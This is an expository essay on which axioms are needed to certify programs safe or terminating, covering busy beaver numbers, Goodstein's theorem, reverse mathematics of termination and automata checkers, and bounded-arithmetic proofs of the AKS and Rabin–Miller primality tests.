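The *busy beaver* number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s. Anyone who knows BB(n) can in principle check the safety of any n-state machine by running it for BB(n) steps. If some n-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, then ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n), because that value and a long but finite calculation would together prove that ZF is consistent. A 215-state machine can do this search, so ZF cannot determine BB(215).

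In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many are copies of one another with the states renamed, or differ only in instructions that they never reach. Excluding these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to examine. The proof includes programs that decide whether a machine halts and proofs that these programs are correct. Coq runs the programs when it checks the theorem.

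Most of them look for an invariant that rules out halting. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered its behaviour by direct simulation. The whole proof uses one axiom beyond Coq's built-in rules, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean for all but two machines, and the translation was complete by the end of the month.

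The smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot determine BB(20) and that PA cannot determine BB(10). A comment on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* quotes a suggestion that ZFC might already fail at 7, 8 or 9 states.

At the end of July 2026, 1,064 six-state machines remained undecided. Blanchard and colleagues single out one they call Antihydra. It starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x by 3x/2 and an odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, giving a sequence starting 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. It halts if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this below 1 in 10^224,000,000, but the collaboration had no proof that it never happens. Nobody has shown that a proof would need strong axioms, and the obstacle may only be a missing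 idea. The same was true of the Riemann hypothesis until Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. A 744-state machine halts only if the hypothesis is false, so we now know that it runs forever, although it has more than three times as many states as a machine that ZF cannot prove runs forever.

### Axioms that add nothing

Some programs need stronger axioms, but many famous axioms certify no additional programs. A *conservation theorem* states that adding certain axioms to a theory yields no new theorems of a given kind. Such theorems grew out of David Hilbert's programme of the 1920s, which aimed to use finite methods to justify reasoning about infinite sets. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) explains that the methods for turning infinitary proofs into finite ones typically establish conservation as well as consistency.

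The axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis add no arithmetical theorems to ZF. The continuum hypothesis is the statement that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that every universe of sets that satisfies ZF contains a constructible universe in which both axioms hold. The two universes have the same natural numbers, so the same statements of arithmetic are true in both. If ZF with both axioms proves that a program is safe, then the program is safe in the constructible universe and therefore in the original one, so ZF alone can prove it. The negation of the continuum hypothesis adds no arithmetical theorems either. Paul Cohen's method of forcing makes the hypothesis false by adding new sets of natural numbers to a universe, and it leaves the natural numbers themselves unchanged, so the same statements of arithmetic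 remain true.

Weak König's lemma states that an infinite tree whose branches split at most two ways has an infinite path. Analysts use it to prove, for example, that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Harvey Friedman showed in the 1970s that adding it to RCA₀, the usual base theory of reverse mathematics, yields no Π2 theorems beyond those of primitive recursive arithmetic. That theory is much weaker than PA and deals only with functions computable with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. So accepting proofs that use the lemma does not let an overseer certify any more programs as never failing or as always answering.

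Consistency strength helps prove "never" claims. If ZFC proves that a program is safe, then PA + Con(ZFC) proves it too, because PA can carry out the previous section's argument that a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 statement. So a checker that accepts only PA and this one extra axiom, with no axioms about infinite sets, can certify every program that ZFC can prove safe. In the other direction, if PA can derive Con(PA) from a Π1 statement, then PA proves that the statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA with some additional axiom. Hamkins and Stonestrom attribute this result to Friedman, Goldfarb and Harrington.

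Adding a large cardinal axiom to ZFC raises its consistency strength, so the resulting theory can prove that more programs never fail. But BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus one such axiom, and that theory cannot prove that the machine never halts if the theory is consistent.

Consistency strength is easiest to use when any two theories can be compared. Walsh reports that the theories mathematicians actually use do line up in order of strength, from weak fragments of arithmetic to set theory with large cardinals, and that those extending set theory agree with one another about arithmetic. Nobody has proved that all natural theories must line up this way, partly because "natural" has no definition in this context. Some artificial statements can't be compared. Hamkins and Stonestrom show that any ordering a computer can decide occurs as the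 order of strength among statements of the form "n never appears", so there are infinitely many safe programs whose safety claims are pairwise incomparable in strength.

Hamkins also doubts that the natural theories are as orderly as they look. One of his examples is a cautious version of ZFC that lists the usual axioms but stops if it finds a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. If no such proof exists, this version has the same axioms as ZFC but strictly lower consistency strength. Arguably, a careful person would use ZFC this way. As with Turing's notations, an overseer has to specify how the axioms are described as well as which axioms to use.

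### Goodstein's theorem

Consistency statements are not enough to prove claims that a program always answers eventually. The standard example is a theorem about sequences that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, and so on. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The second replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and later steps continue the pattern. For example, 4 = 2² becomes 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. The next three numbers are 41, 60 and 83. The theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The sequence starting from 4 takes a number of steps with about 121 million digits to get there.

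The proof replaces the base at each stage with ω. The sequence starting at 4 becomes ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and so on. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller each time, and changing the base doesn't change it. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the original sequence must end.

The ordinals in this proof are those below ε₀, the first ordinal that cannot be reached by finite sums and powers of ω. Chow writes them as finite nested lists, with a mechanical rule for telling which of two is larger. But PA cannot prove that no sequence of them decreases forever. Gentzen derived Con(PA) from that principle by elementary means, so if PA could prove the principle, it could also prove its own consistency, which would contradict Gödel's second theorem.

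Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Goodstein's theorem has no proof in PA. For each starting number, PA can in principle calculate the whole sequence and so prove that it ends. PA cannot prove the general statement because the lengths of the sequences grow too fast as the starting number increases. Beklemishev and Pakhomov describe a hierarchy of functions that begins with F₀(x) = x + 1. Each later function applies the one before it x times, so F₁(x) = 2x and F₂(x) = x·2ˣ. The hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals, and the function at ε₀ grows faster than any computable function that PA can prove always gives an answer. The lengths of Goodstein's sequences grow about as fast as the function at ε₀.

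Adding true Π1 axioms to PA doesn't help it prove Goodstein's theorem. Suppose PA plus the true axiom "every x passes test R" proved the theorem. Then PA alone would prove that a search for either the end of a Goodstein sequence or an x that fails R always stops. Since no x fails R, the search would run to the end of the sequence, and PA cannot prove that searches this long always stop. So although PA + Con(ZFC) can prove safe every program that ZFC can, it cannot prove that a program computing Goodstein sequences always finishes, which ZFC proves easily.

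Adding a deadline turns "always answers" into a Π1 claim. But if PA can prove that the deadline is finite for every input, this program will miss it for some starting number.

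## Axioms needed to justify a checking method

Many checkers approve a program if it passes some test that doesn't involve reading a formal proof. Running the test on one program is a finite calculation, which needs hardly any axioms. But the claim that the test never approves a bad program covers infinitely many programs, and proving it may require strong axioms. Similarly, PA can prove that any given Goodstein sequence ends, but it cannot prove that they all do.

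The Coq proof of the fifth busy beaver value includes correctness proofs for the halting tests it runs. An overseer who uses a test without such a proof is assuming that the test is correct.

### Reverse mathematics

In reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman founded in 1975, mathematicians start from a theorem and look for the axioms it needs. This reverses the usual order, in which they start from axioms and see which theorems follow. As Patey (2016) describes in *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems*, they first find axioms that are enough to prove the theorem when added to a weak base theory. They then add the theorem itself to the base theory and try to prove those axioms from it.

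This second proof is called a *reversal*. If it succeeds, the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, because any assumptions that prove the theorem over the base theory also prove the axioms. For example, the theorem that continuous functions on a closed interval have a maximum needs weak König's lemma, because the theorem implies the lemma over the base theory.

These theories are about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A set can encode an infinite object, such as an endless run of a program. The theories differ mainly in their *comprehension axioms*, which guarantee that the numbers with a given property form a set.

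| Theory | Properties that define a set |
|---|---|
| RCA₀, the usual base theory | Those that a computer can decide, given the sets already available |
| ACA₀ | Those expressible with "every number" and "some number" |
| Π¹₁-comprehension | Those that also use one block of "every set" |
| Π¹₂-comprehension | Those of the form "for every set there is a set such that..." |
| Π¹₃-comprehension | Those with three alternating blocks of "every set" and "some set" |
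| Full second-order arithmetic | All those expressible in the language |

The raised 1 in these names marks quantifiers over sets rather than numbers. ACA₀ proves the same statements of pure arithmetic as PA. According to *How unprovable is Rabin's decidability theorem?* (Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski, 2018), most theorems that logicians have analysed need no more than ACA₀, and theorems that need more than Π¹₁-comprehension are quite exceptional.

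Theories can also differ in how much induction they include. RCA₀ has induction only for Σ1 properties. *Σ2 induction* extends induction to properties of the form "there is an x such that every y passes a test".

Suppose a server produces an endless log of event codes, each between 0 and k. Among the codes that appear infinitely often, one must be the highest. RCA₀ can prove this for any particular k by going through the cases, but it cannot prove it for all k at once. "Code i appears only finitely often" means that there is a moment after which i never appears. This is a Σ2 property, and RCA₀ lacks the induction for Σ2 properties that we would naturally use. *The Logical Strength of Büchi's Decidability Theorem* (Kołodziejczyk, Michalewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that the general statement is equivalent to Σ2 induction over RCA₀.

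### Proving that programs stop

Consider this program, an example from Steila and Yokoyama (2018), in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem*:

    while x > 0 and y > 0:
        if x > y:
            (x, y) = (y, 2^(x+y))
        else:
            (x, y) = (x, y - 1)

If it starts at (3, 2), it jumps to (2, 32), counts y down to 1, jumps to (1, 8), and counts y down to 0, which takes 41 steps in total. If it starts at (10, 9), it takes 699,021 steps.

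Neither variable falls at every step, but for any two moments in a run, either x or y is lower at the later one. The first branch lowers x and the second leaves it unchanged, so if the program used the first branch at all between the two moments, x is lower. If it used only the second branch, y is lower.

In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko proved that this kind of argument always works. They showed that a program terminates exactly when there is a finite list of relations such that any earlier and later state in a run stand in at least one of them, and none of them allows an infinite sequence of states in which each is related to the next. Examples of such relations are "x was positive and has fallen" and "y was positive and has fallen". In *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices*, Gasarch (2011) names several termination checkers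 that use this method or related ones, including Terminator and AProVE.

The relations must cover all pairs of states, not just successive ones. For example, a program might alternate forever between states A and B. The relations "from A to B" and "from B to A" cover each individual step, and neither allows two steps in a row. But neither covers the two steps that lead from A back to A.

The usual proof of the theorem uses *Ramsey's theorem for pairs*, which says that if we colour every pair of natural numbers with one of finitely many colours, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. If a program had an infinite run, we could colour each pair of moments in it by a relation that covers that pair. By Ramsey's theorem, there would be infinitely many moments whose pairs all fall under one relation. The states at those moments would form an infinite sequence in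 that relation, which contradicts the assumption that the relation allows no such sequence.

This argument uses only neighbouring pairs in the infinite set, so a weaker principle is enough. It states that there is an infinite increasing sequence of numbers in which all pairs of consecutive terms have the same colour. Steila and Yokoyama prove that the termination theorem for k relations is equivalent over RCA₀ to this weak Ramsey principle for k colours.

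The proof of the reversal is short. It starts with any colouring and a program that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. Each colour gives a relation that holds between an earlier and a later number if their pair has that colour. These relations cover every pair of moments, but the program never stops. By the termination theorem, at least one relation must therefore allow an infinite sequence, which is the sequence the weak principle requires.

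Gasarch asked whether any program's termination proof requires the full Ramsey theorem. Steila and Yokoyama conclude that none does, because the weak principle is strictly weaker than the full theorem.

The analysis also bounds running times. The weak principle follows from a theory that can prove termination only for primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using loops whose number of repetitions is set before the loop starts. So if the program's steps and the limits on how long a sequence in each relation can be are primitive recursive, the program's running time has a primitive recursive bound.

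A more precise result uses almost the same hierarchy of functions as the one used for Goodstein sequences. Suppose k relations cover the program, and neither the size of its states at each step nor the length of sequences in each relation grows faster than F_h. Then the program stops within F_{k+h+5} steps. This bound can be much larger than the actual number of steps. For example, the two-variable program needs only about (2/3)·4ˣ steps when it starts from (x, x − 1).

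Often each relation has a natural number that must decrease, as x and y do here. In that case RCA₀ proves the termination theorem for any fixed number of relations, but not for all numbers at once. Each certificate lists a definite number of relations, so RCA₀ is enough to justify the checker's verdict on it. Justifying the checker itself, which accepts lists of any length, requires stronger axioms.

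Justifying even a single verdict sometimes requires more than RCA₀. *Size-change termination*, another automated method, builds a small graph for each function call, recording which arguments fall and which do not rise. The checker combines the graphs of successive calls until no new ones appear. It then tests whether each graph that is unchanged when combined with itself has an argument that falls from one call to the next.

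The Ackermann function is a good test case. It is defined by A(0, y) = y + 1, A(x, 0) = A(x − 1, 1) and otherwise A(x, y) = A(x − 1, A(x, y − 1)). In each recursive call, either x falls, or x stays the same and y falls. These two cases give two graphs. Combining them yields no new ones, and an argument falls in each, so the function passes. A person can do this check on paper in a minute, but RCA₀ cannot prove that the function always gives an answer, because it grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

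The checker tests finitely many graphs to establish that in every infinite sequence of calls some value would fall infinitely often. Frittaion, Steila and Yokoyama (2016), in *The strength of the SCT criterion*, prove that the correctness of this test is equivalent to Σ2 induction over RCA₀. Proving that every program that passes the test terminates requires stronger axioms. According to Frittaion, Pelupessy and colleagues (2017), in *The strength of SCT soundness*, the statement that all such programs terminate is equivalent to the principle that no sequence of ordinals below ω^(ω^ω) decreases forever. PA can prove that principle for any explicitly given sequence, since ω^(ω^ω) is well below ε₀.

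### Properties of infinite runs

Many programs, such as servers, are meant to run indefinitely. Engineers use *model checkers* to determine whether every possible run of such a program meets a specification, for instance that every request eventually gets an answer.

A model checker can represent the specification as a *Büchi automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads an endless sequence of events. At each event, the automaton may have several possible moves. It accepts the sequence if some series of moves takes it through an accepting state infinitely often.

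A run violates the specification if the automaton rejects it, which means that every possible series of choices fails. This is awkward to search for, so the model checker builds a second automaton, the *complement*, which accepts exactly the sequences that the first one rejects. It combines the complement with the system and searches the resulting finite graph for a loop, reachable from the start, that passes through an accepting state. If there is no such loop, no run violates the specification. But if the complement missed some rejected sequences, the model checker could approve a faulty system.

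J. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that every such automaton has a complement. In his construction, the complement guesses how to cut the sequence into a first block followed by infinitely many blocks that all have the same effect on the original automaton. The effect of a block is a finite table. For each pair of states, it records whether the automaton can get from the first to the second while reading the block, and whether it can pass an accepting state on the way. The tables for the first block and the later blocks together determine whether the original automaton accepts the sequence.

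The construction works only if every sequence can be cut up in this way, which *additive Ramsey's theorem* guarantees. The theorem is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, restricted to colourings in which the colours of two adjacent blocks determine the colour of the combined block. The tables have this property.

Kołodziejczyk and colleagues prove that the following are equivalent over RCA₀:

- Σ2 induction
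- additive Ramsey's theorem
- the statement that every Büchi automaton has a complement

One of the proofs derives Σ2 induction from the existence of complements. Suppose Σ2 induction fails. Then for some k there is an endless log of codes from 0 to k in which no code is the highest to appear infinitely often. This is impossible when k is an ordinary number, but some models of RCA₀ also contain "infinite" nonstandard numbers. Let A be an automaton that picks a code at some moment, and from then on checks that this code keeps appearing and that no higher one appears. A rejects the log whichever code it picks and whenever it does so, so A's complement accepts the log.

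The complement has finitely many states, so while reading the log it visits some accepting state twice. If the events between the two visits repeated forever, the complement would accept the resulting sequence. But a sequence that ends by repeating one block has a highest recurring code, the highest code in the block, so A accepts it too. An automaton and its complement cannot accept the same sequence, so Σ2 induction must hold.

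Kołodziejczyk and colleagues describe Büchi's theorem as unprovable in RCA₀ "but only barely". Σ2 induction does not assert that any new sets exist, and the theorem would still be true if the only sets were those a computer can decide. For any one automaton, a proof in RCA₀ can replace the induction with a finite list of cases, because the number of states is fixed.

The termination theorem is different because even for two relations it requires sets that a computer cannot decide. For any fixed number of relations, two or more, neither the termination theorem nor Σ2 induction implies the other over RCA₀. So two checking methods can't always be ranked by strength, even when both are only slightly beyond computable mathematics.

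### Properties of branching runs

Suppose a system can continue in one of two ways at each step, depending on what its user does. Its possible histories then form an infinite tree that splits in two at every node. Some specifications are about the tree rather than any single run. One example is "Whatever has happened so far, the user can still make the system stop", because it depends on which continuations are possible after each history.

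Michael Rabin proved in 1969 that an algorithm can decide every statement about this tree in *monadic second-order logic*, which can quantify over nodes and sets of nodes. The proof again translates statements into automata and requires complementing those automata. A tree automaton reads the label of a node, chooses a move, and sends one copy of itself down each branch. Each state has a number called its rank. The automaton accepts the tree if it can choose its moves so that, on every path, the lowest rank that occurs infinitely often is even.

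Modern proofs construct the complement using a game. One player, Automaton, chooses the automaton's moves. The other, Pathfinder, chooses left or right at each node and tries to find a path on which the lowest recurring rank is odd. The automaton accepts the tree exactly when Automaton has a winning strategy. The complement accepts the tree if it can guess a winning strategy for Pathfinder. This is correct only if Pathfinder has a winning strategy whenever Automaton has none. A game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy, and proofs that infinite games are determined are known for needing strong axioms.

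Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski show that Π¹₃-comprehension is enough to prove the complementation theorem. Neither Π¹₂-comprehension nor the stronger Δ¹₃-comprehension is enough. The decidability result itself has the same lower bound, even for statements with only three alternating blocks of set quantifiers, so no other approach to Rabin's theorem can avoid it.

The two levels again differ in whether they prove each case separately or all cases at once. For any fixed number of ranks, Π¹₂-comprehension proves that the games are determined. It also proves that if the games with ranks up to x are determined, so are those with ranks up to x + 1. It cannot then prove determinacy for every x by induction, because the statement is too complex for its induction axioms. Adding induction for one more level of formulas makes the proof possible.

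Suppose some machine correctly decides statements about the tree. For each x, the claim that the games with ranks up to x are determined is such a statement. "The machine answers yes for x" is a simple property of x, so we can use ordinary induction on it to conclude that all the games are determined. Accepting that the machine is correct therefore has the same effect as adding an axiom. Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski show that this axiom is a *reflection principle*, which states that every Π¹₃ sentence provable from Π¹₂-comprehension is true. The decidability result is equivalent to this principle over Π¹₂-comprehension. By Gödel's second theorem, Π¹₂-comprehension cannot prove this principle.

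Full second-order arithmetic is stronger still, but it is also too weak for slightly more complex games, whose winning conditions have one more alternation of "every" and "some" over numbers. *Determinacy and reflection principles in second-order arithmetic* (Pacheco and Yokoyama, 2022) shows that the determinacy of all these games is equivalent to a reflection principle for full second-order arithmetic, so the theory cannot prove it. *The Limits of Determinacy in Higher-Order Arithmetic* (2024) extends the pattern to theories that also cover sets of sets.

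### When the axioms matter to an overseer

The theorem behind the tools for branching runs needs stronger axioms than almost any other result that reverse mathematicians have examined, while the theorem behind the tools for single runs is barely beyond computable mathematics. The computations don't reflect this difference. Both kinds of tool turn a specification into an automaton, complement it and solve a problem on a finite graph, so they look much alike to an engineer. The last step of Rabin's procedure for branching runs, for example, is to find the winner of a game on a finite graph. A theory much weaker than PA, with reasoning tied to polynomial time, already proves that such games are determined.

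The strong axioms are also unnecessary for many of the systems that engineers build. Rabin's theorem covers all labelled trees, including trees that no computer could generate, but the tree of a finite-state system's possible histories has only finitely many different subtrees. Kołodziejczyk and Michalewski show that ACA₀ proves that the games on such trees are determined. ACA₀ is therefore enough to justify using the complement of a tree automaton to check a finite-state system, as long as the specification is already an automaton. The stronger axioms are needed when the specification quantifies over arbitrary sets of nodes.

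These differences in axioms matter little in practice, because ZFC proves every comprehension axiom in the table, and people who verify software accept ZFC or something stronger. Hardly anyone doubts Π¹₃-comprehension, and a programming error in the complementation code is a much more likely source of false approvals. The axioms behind a branching-time model checker are therefore not a good reason to distrust it.

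The axioms matter if the overseer has chosen a checker with a weak theory and an AI system then proposes a faster way of checking. A checker based on ACA₀ can accept a proof that a new procedure for complementing Büchi automata is correct, but it can never accept one for Rabin's procedure, however capable the prover is, because no such proof exists in ACA₀. The overseer must either add an axiom or refuse to install Rabin's procedure. If the overseer refuses, the prover can still use the procedure privately to find out which systems are safe, and then look for a separate ACA₀ proof for each one. The checker must then verify each of these proofs, and some may be very long.

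## Proofs that use only efficient reasoning

ACA₀ is weak by the standards of set theory, but its proofs can still refer to numbers too long for any computer to write down. A stricter overseer could accept only proofs that use quickly computable concepts. *Bounded arithmetic* is a family of theories, all weaker than PA, that limit reasoning in roughly this way.

"Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. The length of a number is its number of digits, so a 300-digit number is a short input. Adding two 300-digit numbers takes a few hundred steps, while looking for a divisor of a 300-digit number by trying every candidate up to its square root takes about 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

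### Three theories and their induction

The theories differ mainly in the induction they allow.

| Theory | Form of induction | Properties it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| PV₁ | From x to x + 1 | Those a program can test in polynomial time |
| S¹₂ | From x/2, rounded down, to x | Those of the form "some y below a given bound passes a polynomial-time test" |
| T₂ | From x to x + 1 | Those built with any number of "every" and "some", each limited to numbers below a given bound |

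As a formula, the induction in S¹₂ is

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(⌊x/2⌋) → φ(x)) → φ(a).

Ordinary induction takes a million steps to reach a = 1,000,000. Induction that steps from a/2, rounded down, to a takes only 20, because halving a million 20 times, rounding down each time, gives 0.

PV₁ has a symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm. It can use ordinary induction because its properties are easy to test. Suppose a property holds at 0 and fails at a. A program can test the midpoint, keep the half in which the property changes from true to false, and repeat. It soon finds an x such that the property holds at x but fails at x + 1, so the induction step was false. Bydžovský, Krajíček and Oliveira (2020), in *Consistency of Circuit Lower Bounds with Bounded Theories*, note that PV₁ proves its induction by formalising this search. They add that PV₁ is stronger than it looks, since it can prove some of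 the deepest theorems of complexity theory.

However, none of these theories can prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. This follows from a theorem of Rohit Parikh, which Pudlák (2020) states in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*. When such a theory proves that every x has a y with some bounded property, it also proves that some such y has length at most polynomial in the length of x. PA has a similar but much higher limit on how fast y can grow with x, which is why it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

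### Witnessing

If PV₁ or S¹₂ proves that every x has a y that passes a given polynomial-time test, then some polynomial-time program computes such a y from x. Logicians call results of this kind *witnessing theorems*, and Samuel Buss proved the one for S¹₂. In general, a proof that something exists usually gives no practical way to find it.

Each axiom of PV₁ states that all numbers pass some quick test, and none asserts that anything exists. By Herbrand's theorem, a PV₁ proof that every x has a correct y therefore yields a finite list of polynomial-time programs. For each x, at least one of them outputs a correct y, which we can find by running them all and testing their outputs.

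Roughly, a proof of the induction step in S¹₂ contains a quick way to turn a y for ⌊x/2⌋ into a y for x. Starting from a y for 0, a program can find a y for one million in 20 conversions. With the ordinary induction of T₂, it might need a million conversions, so a proof in T₂ does not in general yield a fast program.

### A fast test for primes

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first method that tells in polynomial time, without using randomness, whether a number is prime. Their *AKS test* starts from a fact about polynomials. If n is prime, then (X + a)ⁿ and Xⁿ + a have the same coefficients, once we replace each coefficient by its remainder on division by n. For example:

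- (X + 1)³ = X³ + 3X² + 3X + 1, which becomes X³ + 1.
- (X + 1)⁴ = X⁴ + 4X³ + 6X² + 4X + 1, which becomes X⁴ + 2X² + 1. The extra 2X² shows that 4 is not prime.

For a 300-digit n, the expansion has about 10³⁰⁰ terms. The AKS test therefore replaces X^r by 1 for a suitable small r, which leaves only r terms. This loses information, so the test compensates by trying many values of a. Given n > 1, it works as follows:

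1. If n is a perfect power, such as 5³, reject it.
2. Find the smallest r for which n, n², n³ and so on first leave remainder 1 on division by r at an exponent above (log₂ n)².
3. If n shares with some number up to r a divisor greater than 1 and less than n, reject n. Otherwise, if n ≤ r, accept it.
4. For each a up to a limit that is polynomial in the length of n, compare the shortened versions of (X + a)ⁿ and Xⁿ + a. If any pair differs, reject n.
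5. Otherwise accept n.

A rejection at step 1 or step 3 comes with a divisor of n, but a rejection at step 4 shows only that a divisor exists.

The primality test is correct if it never accepts a composite number and never rejects a prime. In *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, Jalali and Ježil (2026) asked how weak a theory can be and still prove that the test meets both conditions.

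### Why PV₁ probably cannot justify the rejections

The program itself is no obstacle, because PV₁ has a symbol for it. But a proof in PV₁ that AKS never rejects a prime would give us a fast factoring algorithm:

1. The claim means that if AKS rejects n, then n has a divisor between 1 and n.
2. So for every n > 1 there is a y such that either AKS accepts n or y is a divisor of n between 1 and n. A program can check this quickly for a given n and y, by running AKS and doing one division.
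3. By the witnessing theorem, a PV₁ proof of this would yield a polynomial-time program f that computes such a y from n.
4. Suppose n is composite. AKS rejects it, as ordinary mathematics proves, so f(n) has to be a divisor.
5. We can then split n into f(n) and n/f(n) and treat each part the same way until AKS accepts every part. A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so the whole factorisation takes polynomial time.

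PV₁ cannot prove that AKS never rejects a prime unless a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists for ordinary computers. Nobody has published such an algorithm, and Jalali and Ježil consider one extremely unlikely.

This argument doesn't yield a factoring algorithm from PV₁'s trivial proof that every n > 1 is either prime or has a divisor between 1 and n. The definition of "prime" refers to all possible divisors, so it isn't a quick test and the witnessing theorem doesn't apply. The theorem applies once the fast AKS test replaces the definition.

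S¹₂ cannot prove the claim either, under the same assumption. Adding true axioms of the form "every number passes this quick test" does not help, because Buss's theorem, as Pudlák states it, still holds with such axioms. Similarly, adding true Π1 axioms did not help PA prove Goodstein's theorem.

The claim that AKS never accepts a composite has this form. It says that for every n and y, if AKS accepts n and y divides n, then y is 1 or n. The claim doesn't require finding a divisor, so a proof would not give us a factoring algorithm. Both claims about AKS are Π1 in the earlier classification, because a machine can search all the numbers up to n for a divisor. They fall into different classes only when the search has to be quick.

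As a checker for the claim "n is prime", AKS is sound if it never passes a composite and complete if it never rejects a prime. The obstacle therefore affects completeness, which an overseer can more easily do without than soundness. But someone who acts on rejections needs them to be right. For example, a fast scanner might flag software as exploitable without producing an exploit. If PV₁ proved that the scanner never raises a false alarm, and a program could quickly check whether an exploit works, the proof would yield a fast program for writing exploits for the software the scanner flags.

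### A theory that is strong enough

Jalali and Ježil prove both claims in T₂ extended with functions that count how many numbers below a bound have a given property. They first work in S¹₂ with a form of the pigeonhole principle and two algebraic axioms, then show that T₂ with counting proves the added principle and axioms.

The first axiom generalises *Fermat's little theorem*, which states that aᵖ and a leave the same remainder when divided by a prime p. The axiom states that (X + a)ᵖ and Xᵖ + a agree after the shortening that AKS uses. With this axiom, S¹₂ proves that AKS never rejects a prime. So S¹₂ cannot prove the axiom itself unless factoring is easy.

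The usual proof of the axiom expands (X + a)ᵖ. Each coefficient between the first and the last is a multiple of p!/(i!(p − i)!). This number is divisible by p because p divides p! but neither i! nor (p − i)!. For a 300-digit p, the number p! has more than 10³⁰⁰ digits, so proofs in PV₁ and S¹₂ cannot use it. Jalali and Ježil carry out the proof in an equivalent version of T₂ with counting, which has a second kind of object for data of this size.

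A finite field is a finite number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The second axiom provides a function that gives each root of a polynomial over such a field a different number between 1 and the polynomial's degree. This expresses, without counting the roots, that a polynomial has no more roots than its degree.

Jalali and Ježil use this axiom to prove that AKS never passes a composite. Suppose AKS accepts n, and let p be a suitable prime factor of n. The original proof considers all products of the polynomials X + a from step 4, and treats two products as equal if they leave the same remainder on division by a certain polynomial, with coefficients taken modulo p. It then estimates how many different products there are, using a number N that is larger than n^(log₂ n):

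- There are at least 2N different products.
- If n is not a power of p, all the products are roots of a single polynomial of degree at most N, so there are at most N of them.

These bounds contradict each other, so n must be a power of p. Step 1 would have rejected n if it were p² or a higher power, so n = p.

Collections this large cannot be counted in S¹₂, so Jalali and Ježil replace each bound with a function. One function assigns a different product to each of 2N numbers, and the other assigns a different number from a set of N to each product. Composing them would assign each of the 2N numbers a different number from the set of N, which the pigeonhole principle rules out.

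So the claim that is unprovable in PV₁ if factoring is hard has a short proof from one extra axiom. The only known proof in bounded arithmetic that AKS never accepts a composite number is much longer and uses both axioms as well as the pigeonhole principle, but nobody has shown that PV₁ can't prove this result.

AKS is an efficient program, but the known proof that it is correct relies on numbers and collections that no efficient program could write out. Nobody has proved a reversal, so T₂ with counting may not be necessary. Jalali and Ježil ask whether T₂ with just the pigeonhole principle is enough. They doubt that T₂ alone is enough, because over T₂ even Fermat's little theorem implies a case of the pigeonhole principle that nobody has proved in T₂.

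An overseer with a weak checker can instead add the generalised Fermat axiom, which is a theorem of ordinary mathematics, or require the prover to supply a divisor with each rejection. The checker can confirm the divisor with one division, but the prover must be able to factor the number, which may be much harder than running AKS.

### The Rabin–Miller test

In practice, people usually test large numbers with the faster *Rabin–Miller test*, which uses randomness. It picks a random a below n and writes n − 1 as 2ˢd with d odd. It accepts n if aᵈ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, or if aᵈ or any number obtained by squaring it up to s − 1 times in a row leaves remainder n − 1.

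For n = 13 and a = 2, we have 12 = 2² × 3. The two numbers are 2³ = 8 and 8² = 64, and 64 leaves remainder 12 when divided by 13, so the test accepts 13. For n = 15 and a = 2, we have 14 = 2 × 7, and 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15, so the test rejects 15 without finding its factors 3 and 5. The test never rejects a prime, and it passes an odd composite for at most a quarter of the choices of a, so repeating it with random choices of a makes errors very rare.

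The difficulty of factoring is an obstacle here too. If PV₁ proved that the test never rejects a prime, the witnessing theorem would provide a program that finds a divisor of n, given n and a choice of a for which the test rejects n. When n is an odd composite, the test rejects it for at least three quarters of the choices of a, so picking a at random and running the program would be a fast randomised factoring algorithm.

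Emil Jeřábek proved the Rabin–Miller test correct in S²₂ plus two versions of the pigeonhole principle. S²₂ is like S¹₂, but its induction covers properties with one more alternation of "some" and "every". T₂ with counting proves all these axioms. The known correctness proof for the randomized Rabin–Miller test therefore uses no stronger axioms than the one for the deterministic AKS test, and apparently weaker ones.

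### Is factoring still hard?

All the results above about what PV₁ cannot prove assume that no ordinary computer can factor in polynomial time. Peter Shor's fast factoring algorithm works only on a quantum computer, as Recht (2026) explains in *Cryptopocalypse*. It doesn't affect the argument for AKS, because a PV₁ proof would yield a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

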